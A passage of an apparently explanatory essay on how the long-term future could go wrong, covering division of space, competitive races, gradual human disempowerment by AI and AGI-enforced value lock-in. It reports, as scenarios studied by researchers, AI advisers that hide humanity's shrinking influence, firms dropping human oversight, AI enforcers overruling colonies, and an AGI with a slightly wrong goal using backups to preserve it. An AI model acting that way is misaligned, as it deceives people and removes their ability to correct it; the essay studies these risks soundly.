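All of this is speculative. The online essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* warns that its author is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) gives one reason for doubt. A probe that needs material to copy itself will probably save the most energy by cannibalising another probe, so a developed star system might attract raiders. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way to overcome them. Forethought suggests that defenders' advantage in space could last if it still held at technological maturity, when nothing important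 remained to be invented, but nobody knows which side the last inventions will favour.

Strong defences also don't prevent a coup or a change in values inside a star system, so the borders between groups might last much longer than the values of the people who first drew them.

### First come, first served

If nobody agrees on another rule, the stars will go to whoever gets there first. This favours the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins, just as an auction would favour the richest. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a tiny number of people with little moral diversity could end up in control. Egalitarians would call that a disaster however well the owners behaved. A total utilitarian doesn't object to concentrated ownership in itself, but would expect a terrible loss if the winners cared little about creating good lives, and eagerness to claim galaxies is hardly evidence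 that they care.

One defence of the rule draws on the philosopher John Locke's view that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. New Space Economy's *Who Owns the Sky?* notes that critics contest this theory as a basis for property in space. Locke also required people to leave "enough and as good" for others, which the first claimants could not do if they took everything within reach. Launching a few 30-gram replicators is also very little labour on which to base a claim to a galaxy.

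According to a review in California Globe, Rainer Zitelmann's book *New Space Capitalism* defends ownership on economic grounds, arguing that nobody will build anything in space unless someone owns what is there. This is a good argument for mines, which cost a lot to open. It is much weaker for distant galaxies if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that reaching them would be cheap, because few people would need the promise of a whole galaxy to make the launch worthwhile.

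### Equal shares for everyone alive

Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally would give each person alive today about two and a half. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that if people had little chance to trade, many galaxies would go to owners who had no use for them, squandered them or did harm with them. If one person in a thousand used their share to create suffering, those people would control about 20 million galaxies, which people who prioritize preventing suffering would see as a catastrophe. On the total view, equal shares could also lose most of the possible value if few owners wanted to fill their galaxies with happy lives. The rule is also unequal in that it excludes everyone born after the division, and perhaps all digital beings.

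Letting people trade their shares would put some galaxies to better use, but it might soon concentrate ownership again. The online essay *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* responds to *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which some people buy up other people's galaxies. It compares tradable shares to the vouchers that Russians received when the state sold off its companies in the 1990s. Most people sold their holdings cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. The essay argues that unequal ownership of galaxies would lead to unequal lifespans rather than unequal luxuries, because people could use energy to live longer. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

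The essay proposes shares that nobody can sell, much as many countries forbid people to sell their organs. It also suggests allocating only the nearest thousand light years at first and deciding how to allocate each further shell of space later. *AI 2040* similarly suggests distributing 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. Dividing space in stages would give people a chance to correct mistakes. But a reader of the essay objected that people could clone themselves to collect more in the next round, and someone would have to guard the unallocated regions in the meantime.

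These schemes assume that future courts or governments will respect claims made today. The online discussion *On owning galaxies* addresses doubts about whether property rights will survive the arrival of very powerful AI.

### A permanent nature preserve

Keeping most of the universe empty would suit environmentalists and suffering-focused people who oppose settling other star systems, but it would be a disaster on the total view. Such a preserve would also be the hardest of the three arrangements to maintain, because one group with a replicator could break it. Someone would probably have to station police probes throughout other galaxies to prevent settlement.

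Equal shares would need policing too, and governments could not do it from Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* cites the observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. News of a theft in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth. The article suggests that every probe carry an AI enforcer with the power to overrule everyone in the new colony. The enforcer would stop people from seizing other groups' resources, creating astronomical amounts of suffering or endangering the whole universe, but would otherwise let them govern themselves.

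The article concedes that this would require extensive surveillance and that a badly chosen code might last forever. A flaw shared by every enforcer would endanger all the colonies at once. The article leans against its own proposal unless there are strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow set of rules.

### How much each share matters

Suppose three groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of all resources. The first two achieve 1% of the possible value per unit of resources, and the third achieves all of it. If value grows in proportion to resources, the future is worth

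$$0.60 \times 0.01 + 0.30 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.109$$

or about 0.11. Moving one percentage point of resources from the first group to the third adds 0.01 × (1 − 0.01), which is about 0.01. The future would still be far from mostly great, since the third group would need almost half of all resources for that. But value rises by degrees as the third group's share grows, which is one of the main reasons why *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures cluster into near-worthless and near-best ones. (The example ignores bargaining, which might lead the other two groups to use some of their resources better.)

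Small changes in shares can matter a lot. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving to divide up space, moving that one point would add as much expected value as raising the chance of survival by about 8 percentage points.

The result depends on what the other groups do. If the second group created suffering worth −0.5 per unit, the total would fall to about −0.04, which is worse than extinction. On views that put a low limit on how good a world can be, the third group's 10% might be enough to get close to that limit, and how the rest is divided would hardly matter. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this holds only if the other groups do no harm. If there is no similar limit on how bad a world can be, a minority that creates suffering could outweigh everything good.

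A possible objection is that space might be divided among so many groups that their differences would average out. Suppose there are 10,000 equal groups, each with an independent 10% chance of using its resources as well as the third group does and a 90% chance of achieving only 1% as much. Between 9% and 11% of them will almost certainly turn out well, so the future will be worth about 0.11 regardless of which ones do. On this view, people can influence little after the division, and surviving until then matters most.

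The averaging removes luck, but not influences that affect every group. If better education or more careful reflection before settlement raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the expected value would still rise by about 0.01. The groups would also have a common origin. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star, which would leave little opportunity for colonies to drift from the culture that launched them. The objection is stronger against backing a single faction, because helping one group among 10,000 would achieve almost nothing.

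### Space law in 2025 and 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, through use or occupation, or "by any other means". It covers all celestial bodies, so in principle it applies to other galaxies as well as the Moon. Lawyers disagree about whether it also binds private owners, and whether it covers material someone has already dug up. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* says that until recently people understood the treaty to rule out all these forms of ownership, since private property traditionally depends on a state to guarantee it.

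National laws have moved the other way. In 2015, the United States gave its citizens the right to own resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. An editorial in The Guardian (2025) noted that Britain had not yet done so, and that Russia and China defend space as common property. These laws grant ownership of the ore but not of the asteroid it comes from, a distinction that matters little if a company can remove the whole asteroid. Read literally, a right to keep whatever one extracts might even let someone take Mercury apart without claiming to own it.

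The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, support the same reading of the treaty. They state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and they provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations. The US government's Economic Report of the President (2021) lists the Accords among policies meant to give private investors confidence. The first countries signed in October 2020, and more than 50 had signed by mid-2025, though China and Russia had not. The Accords are not legally binding, and a country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) warns that if one claimant violates another's rights in space, neither has a legal system in which to press its case.

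Recent disputes have mostly been about the Moon. In August 2025, NASA's acting head ordered faster work on a lunar nuclear reactor and warned that the first country to build one could declare a keep-out zone around it. That December, an executive order called for the first parts of a permanent American lunar outpost by 2030. A United Nations working group is drafting principles for the use of space resources, under a plan that runs until 2027. The Guardian's editorial mentions a more restrictive proposal, modelled on Antarctica, that would let people extract what they need to survive, such as water.

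Some researchers want to postpone any division of space until people have had more time to think about it. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. It also recommends that treaties on space resources expire unless countries renew them. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and its members started to negotiate permanent ones after five years. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary. A ban on claiming other star systems would also have to cover industry in our own solar system, since whoever controlled a swarm of collectors around the Sun could launch probes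 before anyone else was ready.

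## Competition that leaves no room for what people value

Groups might race to claim the stars even if all of them would rather wait. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected examples of such traps in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the owners use one, they each earn $700. But an owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, however many others do the same. If every owner reasons this way, profits fall back to zero, which none of them wanted.

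Alexander sees a general pattern in which people compete for one thing, such as profit or territory, and some find they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Their rivals have to do the same or lose. In the end, everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Alexander thinks four things have kept this process in check: spare resources, physical limits (even a cruel employer has to let workers sleep), the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Advanced technology could weaken the first three.

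### Evolution without play or consciousness

Bostrom had applied similar reasoning to evolution in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argued that evolution's path from microbes to humans does not show that it will probably go on producing more worthwhile forms of life. A past trend need not continue, and only intelligent creatures can look back on their own evolution, so they will always find a history that led to intelligence, however rare such histories are.

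Natural selection changes humans too slowly to keep up with technology. A man who cared only about having descendants would be desperate to donate to sperm banks, but few men are. Bostrom thinks this gap between what people want and what would spread their genes could disappear if people became uploads, human minds running on computers. An upload could copy itself in minutes and pass on its traits exactly. If one type of mind were slightly better at earning money to pay for hardware, its copies could soon outnumber all the others.

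In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads start to replace parts of their own minds with modules they buy, first one that does arithmetic better than they can, then others for language and planning. Standard modules work well together, so minds that use them outcompete minds that keep their old faculties. But consciousness may depend on how a human brain combines these abilities. If so, the most competitive systems may eventually have no experiences. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the result as an economy full of technological marvels with nobody to benefit, "a Disneyland without children". On most theories of wellbeing, this economy would have no value, even though its output might still be growing quickly.

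In his other scenario, consciousness survives but almost everything enjoyable disappears. People like art, jokes, games, dancing and conversation because a taste for them helped their ancestors survive or find mates. Some of these activities may have been ways to show good health, since it is hard to be witty without a healthy brain. Uploads could instead let an inspector examine their code. The fittest minds might then be those that did dull, repetitive work without a break.

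Bostrom offers these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts, and both depend on unknown facts. Any mind that is good at planning may be conscious, in which case competition would produce more conscious beings, though not necessarily happy ones. Play may also be useful. If people who take time off have better ideas, employers who allow leisure will outcompete those who ban it, but competition would still preserve only as much leisure as raises output.

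### Hanson's economy of copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson is much less gloomy about such a world. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he tries to predict what would happen if engineers learned to scan human brains and run them as software before they could build other kinds of human-level AI. He calls the copies "ems", short for emulations.

Wages in this world fall close to the cost of staying alive. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em whose work is worth $3. Whoever makes another copy gains $2 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition brings the wage down to about $1. They copy the most productive workers, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand humans. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Many ems are short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire and run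 at a slower speed.

Hanson still thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. They work very long hours, but they never have to be hungry, ill or in pain, and virtual luxuries cost them almost nothing. They have friends, fall in love and take pride in their skills. He points out that most humans in history lived near subsistence without wishing they had never been born. Since there could be billions or trillions of ems, he sees a great deal of good in their world.

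People who hold the total view may agree with him, but those who set a high critical level may not. His verdict also assumes that engineers can copy brains but don't understand them well enough to redesign them, which is why ems keep human friendships and pleasures. If engineers later learned to take minds apart, the outsourcing that Bostrom describes could begin, and Hanson's world might be fairly good but temporary, followed by one empty of what people value.

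In his essay *On Evolved Values*, Hanson accepts that people may choose not to compete and simply enjoy what they value with the resources they have. But they must then expect people like them to have less and less influence. For example, if people who build bridges that benefit everyone have fewer descendants or less influence as a result, later generations will contain fewer people who want to build bridges.

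### What a small difference in saving does

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn the same 5% return. The savers reinvest everything, so they grow by 5% a year. The spenders use a tenth of their return on things they value, such as art and leisure, and grow by 4.5%. With continuous compounding, the savers' wealth after 1,000 years, as a multiple of the spenders', is

$$e^{(0.05 - 0.045) \times 1000} = e^5 \approx 148$$

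or roughly 150. (If returns compound once a year, the multiple is about 118.)

| Years | Savers' wealth as a multiple of spenders' | Spenders' share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 440 | 9 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 148 | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 22,000 | 0.005% |

The spenders lose almost all of their share, but after 1,000 years they are about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ times as rich as when they started. Someone who cares only about whether the spenders live well has little to regret, unless the savers use their power to take what the spenders have. On the total view, the loss is huge if the savers never do anything worthwhile with the other 99.3%.

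The example unrealistically assumes unlimited room for growth. If the two groups began by using as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, and their wealth grew in step with their energy use, they would need the Sun's entire output after about 440 years. The spenders would still have a tenth of everything at that point. Further growth would depend on how quickly the groups could reach other stars, and even expansion at the speed of light would be far slower than 5% a year over long periods.

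The example also assumes that spending brings no economic benefit. If art and leisure made the spenders productive enough to earn 5.56% instead of 5%, they could spend a tenth of that return and still keep up with the savers. It also assumes that nobody switches between saving and spending for a thousand years, though many heirs to great fortunes would rather spend them.

### Saving now and spending later

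By this arithmetic, people who put off spending gain an advantage whatever their values, and they might be saving for something wonderful. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, illustrates this with two civilisations that set out to colonise the universe, one that wants to fill it with happy people and one that only wants to spread as fast as possible.

Shulman thinks they would do almost equally well. The civilisation that wants happy people can expand at full speed and start creating them after its probes have claimed the most distant galaxies within reach. Each probe already needs an enormous amount of data for navigation and manufacturing, so an instruction to create good lives later would barely increase its weight. If this slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light year over a journey of ten billion light years. Random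 delays, such as collisions with dust, would matter far more.

On the total view, if the two civilisations each took half of the reachable universe and the fast spreaders did no harm with theirs, the future would be about half as good as the best feasible one.

Shulman's argument depends on the race to claim galaxies having an end, which it does because the expansion of space limits how far any civilisation can go. In an endless universe full of unclaimed galaxies, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually let the faster civilisation surround the slower one.

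The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general version of the argument in 2013. He thinks natural selection favours patience, because people who care about the distant future will save more, plan further ahead and try harder to influence later generations. Selfish people mostly care about their own lifetimes, so their influence should shrink. He says this hasn't happened historically because animals don't plan far ahead and children inherit their parents' values imperfectly. A charitable foundation also struggles to preserve its values, because it has to keep hiring new staff who bring their own. Machines that could copy their goals exactly would avoid this problem. Christiano guesses that, by his own standards, a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

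*Should we expect the future to be good* disputes all three premises of Christiano's argument: that people who care about the long term will gain influence, that their values will be good enough, and that they will succeed in making the future good. The second premise looks especially weak, because a sect that wants to cover every planet with monuments to its founder can care about the long term just as much as someone who wants happy people.

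Some good things can't be postponed, either. People who want to relieve the suffering of those alive today can't wait a thousand years to do it. Parents can't postpone their children's childhoods. If a society put off all play and friendship for many generations, its members might forget why they were saving.

Waiting also fails if there is never a safe time to stop competing. A patient group can stop once it has claimed its share if star systems are easy to defend, but otherwise it may have to spend most of its resources on weapons forever. The race for territory can also use up the resources at stake. A civilisation might dismantle whole solar systems to make its probes slightly faster, and a patient group would have to do the same while there was still territory to win.

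### Losing influence without a takeover

Christiano's patient investors have to keep control of their investments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this control well before anyone reaches another star, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people deliberately influence these systems, for example by voting or boycotting companies, and partly because the systems can't work without people. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, the dependence will disappear, and deliberate influence may weaken too.

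Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mainly because companies need their work. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms that let AI systems make decisions may outcompete firms that insist on human oversight. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which would make people less competitive even sooner. Eventually, most economic activity might have little to do with what people want.

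Culture depends on people as well. An idea can spread even if it harms the people who hold it, but one that ruins its followers usually disappears with them. AI systems could keep such an idea alive without any human followers. They could also test millions of stories and slogans to find the ones people can't resist, leaving societies little time to learn how to protect themselves.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated security forces and income from AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. People might still vote while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians.

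Each of these changes could speed up the others. Companies that gain from automation can use lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to win laws and attitudes that favour more automation. Attempts to fix one problem may also make another worse. If people lose their wages and the state supports them from taxes on AI, they will have an income but depend entirely on a government that no longer needs their labour or taxes.

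Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the milder, relative case, people are rich and safe but have less and less influence over what happens. In the absolute case, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The relative case is more relevant here, because life could be better than it is today even though people had lost the chance to decide what to do with most of the world's resources.

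*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a stricter test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions without losing power, because they can change the instructions or take the job away. A society's continued ability to do this is a better measure of its freedom than the number of decisions it leaves to machines.

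*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for small-scale versions of the problem in how people use AI assistants today. It treats deferring to an assistant as disempowering in some cases, such as when it gives someone a distorted picture of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't really their own, but not as harmful in itself. The paper also predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems working alone. If so, early job losses might look like ordinary competition between workers.

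### Whether everyone would lose power

A critique, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that even if wages disappear, profits will still go to whoever owns the machines, and the owners will be human unless the law lets AI systems own property. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push their wages down to subsistence, as in Hanson's world, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, a few people would probably become extremely powerful, rather than everyone losing power. The critique's guess is that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

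The podcaster Rob Wiblin raised the same objection about ownership in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud thinks that even people whose personal AI is perfectly loyal could end up in a race to the bottom, because everyone else's AI is competing too.

Ownership also offers less security than wages, because a worker who is robbed can earn more money, while a pensioner who loses a pension may have no way to replace it. If everyone lives on investments, everyone depends on governments to protect those investments. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British tax officials still collect money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example only partly supports the fear of a gradual loss of power, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

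It advises waiting, because people will understand the problem better once the problem begins and will have better AI to help them. This is reasonable if the early stages are visible and reversible. The paper *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process. It argues that instead of waiting, governments should pass such a tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens.

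*Position* compares this danger to countries that live on oil money, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and better show how a government can keep its people comfortable while giving them little say. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a stable democracy before the oil was found and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place first. A tax on AI might add to the problem, because a government that lived on the proceeds would need its citizens' work less.

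*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of company through which AI systems could accumulate resources. In response to worries about disempowerment, it argues that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep the vote, but they fear that voting will no longer make much difference.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people who expect to lose their jobs or rights will organise, protest and fight back, perhaps long before the technology is ready. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fears can ruin a healthy business. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. Jedlička is right, though, that they describe the pressures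 to automate in much more detail than the political reaction. His argument makes a smooth loss of power seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the conflict would end well.

After making these criticisms, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives what its author considers the strongest case for the scenario. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their products. People who give their AI systems more freedom get ahead of their neighbours, even though the systems use some of their resources for goals that nobody values. As in Alexander's lake, each person gains relative to other people while humanity's share of all resources shrinks. Unlike the lake's owners, these people also adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and prefer AI advisers that don't mention this loss.

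### Agreements to limit the race

The owners on the lake could solve their problem with an enforceable rule requiring everyone to run a filter. In Bostrom's scenarios, a law could do the same by taxing minds that do nothing but work and multiply, or by subsidising those that live well. He thinks this might require a world government or something close to one, because any competitor that stayed outside the agreement could keep growing.

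If the savers and spenders agreed that both groups must spend a tenth of their returns, they would grow equally fast and neither would lose influence. With returns of 5% a year, a group that secretly reinvested everything would be only 5% ahead after ten years and 65% ahead after a century, so the others would have plenty of time to notice and respond. In an economy that doubled every month, like Hanson's, the group would build that 65% lead in about seven months.

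Cooperation is also easier with few competitors. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that they deal with each other repeatedly. Each can therefore punish a rival that breaks an agreement, which gives them all a reason to keep it. If their AI advisers are honest, leaders will get clear warnings about where the race is heading.

Such leaders might still fail to agree, because even when a deal would leave everyone better off, each side will want a larger share of the gains. They might also be unable to check whether a rival is running more AI systems than it admits. If governments have already become less responsive to their citizens, the officials who negotiate may not be trying to protect what those citizens value. And settlers who have already left for distant stars may be beyond the reach of any agreement.

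## Reasonable values made permanent too early

An agreement strong enough to end a race could also outlast the beliefs of the people who made it. Suppose a well-meaning government in 1890 could make its constitution permanent. It has reason to feel proud, because slavery ended in the Americas two years earlier, when Brazil became the last country there to abolish it. The government wants to protect elections, courts and a free press from any future despot, so it prevents later generations from changing them.

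A constitution that reflected ordinary opinion in 1890 would have kept women from voting, Africans under foreign rule and gay men in danger of prison for as long as it lasted. No country let women vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893. European powers were dividing up Africa, and Britain and the United States punished sex between men. Under such a constitution, most citizens might still have grown rich, lived long lives and changed their leaders every few years.

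If Williams is right about undiscovered wrongs, a constitution written today would probably contain serious mistakes too. It might treat chickens and conscious software as property forever. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake, because people have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like.

### Lock-in without a tyrant

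Lock-in means entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. It depends on how long an arrangement lasts rather than how rulers treat people, so lock-in and tyranny can each occur without the other. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population, but their rule ended after four years. The permanent constitution of 1890 might never lead to anything so terrible and still do more damage in the long run. If a civilisation lasts a million years and every year could be equally good, ten years without any value would reduce the total by 0.001%. A permanent flaw that removes 5% of the value of every year would reduce it by 5,000 times as much.

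Reasonable people have tried to make bad arrangements permanent. In March 1861, the United States Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Many supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. The war began the next month, and too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Even if enough states had ratified it, only people could have enforced it, and later generations might have ignored it.

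*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a broader definition, in which lock-in happens when the long-run outcome of some feature of the world goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. A society could therefore be locked in and still keep changing, for example if it could never escape a cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, likes this definition because it also covers rulers who could change society but never will. He cares less about whether a ruler or regime survives than about whether their values do, including their rules for revising those values.

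### How a constitution could enforce itself

Rulers who want their values to outlive them have the same problem as Christiano's charitable foundation, because their successors bring values of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, would solve it. Forethought illustrates their argument with a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution:

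1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts this AGI in charge of the country, or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making machines that don't.
3. It stores exact copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single fire or attack can destroy it.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

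MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Digital storage makes the copying far more reliable than any human tradition. Cosmic rays and other disturbances occasionally flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, but a computer can correct these errors by keeping several copies, comparing them every day and restoring each bit to the value most copies have. Finnveden calculates how well this would preserve a petabyte of data (about $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits) over a billion years, assuming each bit has a chance of about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ of flipping on a given day. At that rate, each bit in a single uncorrected copy would flip about five times, so nothing would remain of the original. Three copies would still leave about a million errors, but five would give a 99.99% chance that every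 bit survived.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy and that something keeps replacing worn-out hardware for a billion years. A design mistake present in all five copies would be preserved as reliably as the rest of their contents.

A regime run by machines also avoids the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without interference from abroad, nothing would have forced such a regime to end.

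Lock-in can happen without one dominant power. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police machines to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. Both might want this because it would spare them the losses from wars and trade disputes.

Lock-in could happen even if the population were happy. Like Huxley's Controllers, the makers of digital minds could choose what those minds want, and advanced biology might let people do the same for their children. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictator would probably support the regime because someone had designed them to. A democracy with better intentions could do something similar by ensuring that each new generation shared the moral views of the last. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral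 progress works the same way, it could stop once people chose their children's values.

Adults could also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer might choose a faith that no evidence could shake, or a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might feel strong social pressure to lock in whatever views their community considers decent.

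### What the argument depends on

Storing the goal is the easiest part of making it permanent. The AGI would also have to do all the work of enforcement, including maintaining its own power stations, because human engineers could otherwise stop it by going on strike. Someone would have to give it exactly the intended goal and confirm that they had succeeded. There would also have to be no outsider strong enough to destroy it, which might happen if one power dominated the world or if, as in some accounts of space settlement, territory were much easier to hold than to conquer. Finally, somebody with enough power would have to want the goal to be permanent.

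An AGI's goals might also change as it learns. If engineers could store the goals in a separate file, error correction alone would preserve them. But in today's neural networks, the same numbers seem to store both a system's knowledge and its tendencies, so learning something new could alter its goals. Reloading the original system is meant to catch such changes, but this works only if the original can understand what its successors are doing. A mind from 1890 might approve a plan for managing an economy of digital workers without seeing that the plan no longer served the constitution's purpose.

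Giving an AGI exactly the intended goal may be the hardest requirement to meet, but failing to do so wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal could use the same backups and checks to preserve that goal.

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes, that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case, called his own treatment of it "hand-wavy", and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled much of that gap, but it mostly argues that lock-in would be technically feasible, which leaves the political question of whether anyone would choose lock-in and succeed in imposing it.

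### Using ten years to gain twenty

A ruler can make their rule permanent without having the technology to do so at the start. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can guarantee themselves only ten years in power. They use the ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. If they develop AGI along the way, their temporary advantage can become permanent. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

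How far this process goes depends on whether the risk of failure shrinks. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the rulers have a 90% chance of surviving each one. Ten periods add up to about 10,000 years, and their chance of lasting that long is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

It takes 27 periods to pass a billion years, and the chance of surviving them all is only about 6%. But suppose that the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves with each period, because every success gives the rulers better tools. Their chance of ruling forever is then

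$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \dots \approx 0.81$$

Past rulers did not achieve anything like the second pattern. Dictators became more likely to die as they aged, and each succession put the regime at risk again. A regime might achieve that pattern if it could stop ageing, predict revolts and replace its soldiers with machines.

The first steps could look like ordinary caution. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to create dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make, and governments may respond with widespread surveillance. This would protect the public, but it would also help those in power stay in power. Similarly, if the world began by making only a few minimal moral rules permanent, enforcing them might require more and more permanent rules.

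The process could also preserve better values. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have influenced the very distant future. Their liberal ideas have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years while the country grew more powerful. If the United States led the development of superintelligent AI and built those ideas into AGI-enforced institutions, the founders would have achieved lock-in without having the technology themselves.

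### Estimates of permanent totalitarianism

Before AI became central to the debate, the economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian states, the worst version of this danger, had been short-lived by nature or by luck. Such states try to control every part of their citizens' lives through mass violence, surveillance and an official ideology. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, but a foreign army ended it. China's communists stayed in power after Mao's death, but Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian state would last only if it could choose successors who still believed in its ideology. This is hard while freer countries exist, because future leaders have to learn about the outside world to compete with it, and what they learn may weaken their faith.

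In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He gave an overall figure and four others that depend on how the world develops, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reproduces.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
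|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

Moving from many countries to one multiplies the risk by 250, so the estimate depends mainly on how likely a world government is. Caplan's figures are consistent only if the chance of ending up with one country is at most 20%, since 25% of 20% is already 5%. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could be helping to cause a greater one.

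80,000 Hours later made a rough estimate of the risk over about the next century. It gave a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then try to use it to rule permanently, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. If the risk were the same in each of the next ten centuries, the total would be about 3%, which is close to Caplan's figure. Both estimates are based on little evidence, and doubling all three of 80,000 Hours' numbers would make its result eight times as large.

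The low chance of success partly reflects an expectation that the rest of the world would resist. That makes sense for an openly cruel regime, but people might welcome a permanent constitution that promised peace, elections and prosperity. These estimates therefore leave out most of the lock-in that could lead to a disappointing future. MacAskill's broader guess is that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Many partial changes could together cause that fall, so it does not imply a one-third chance of lock-in.

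### What has lasted so far

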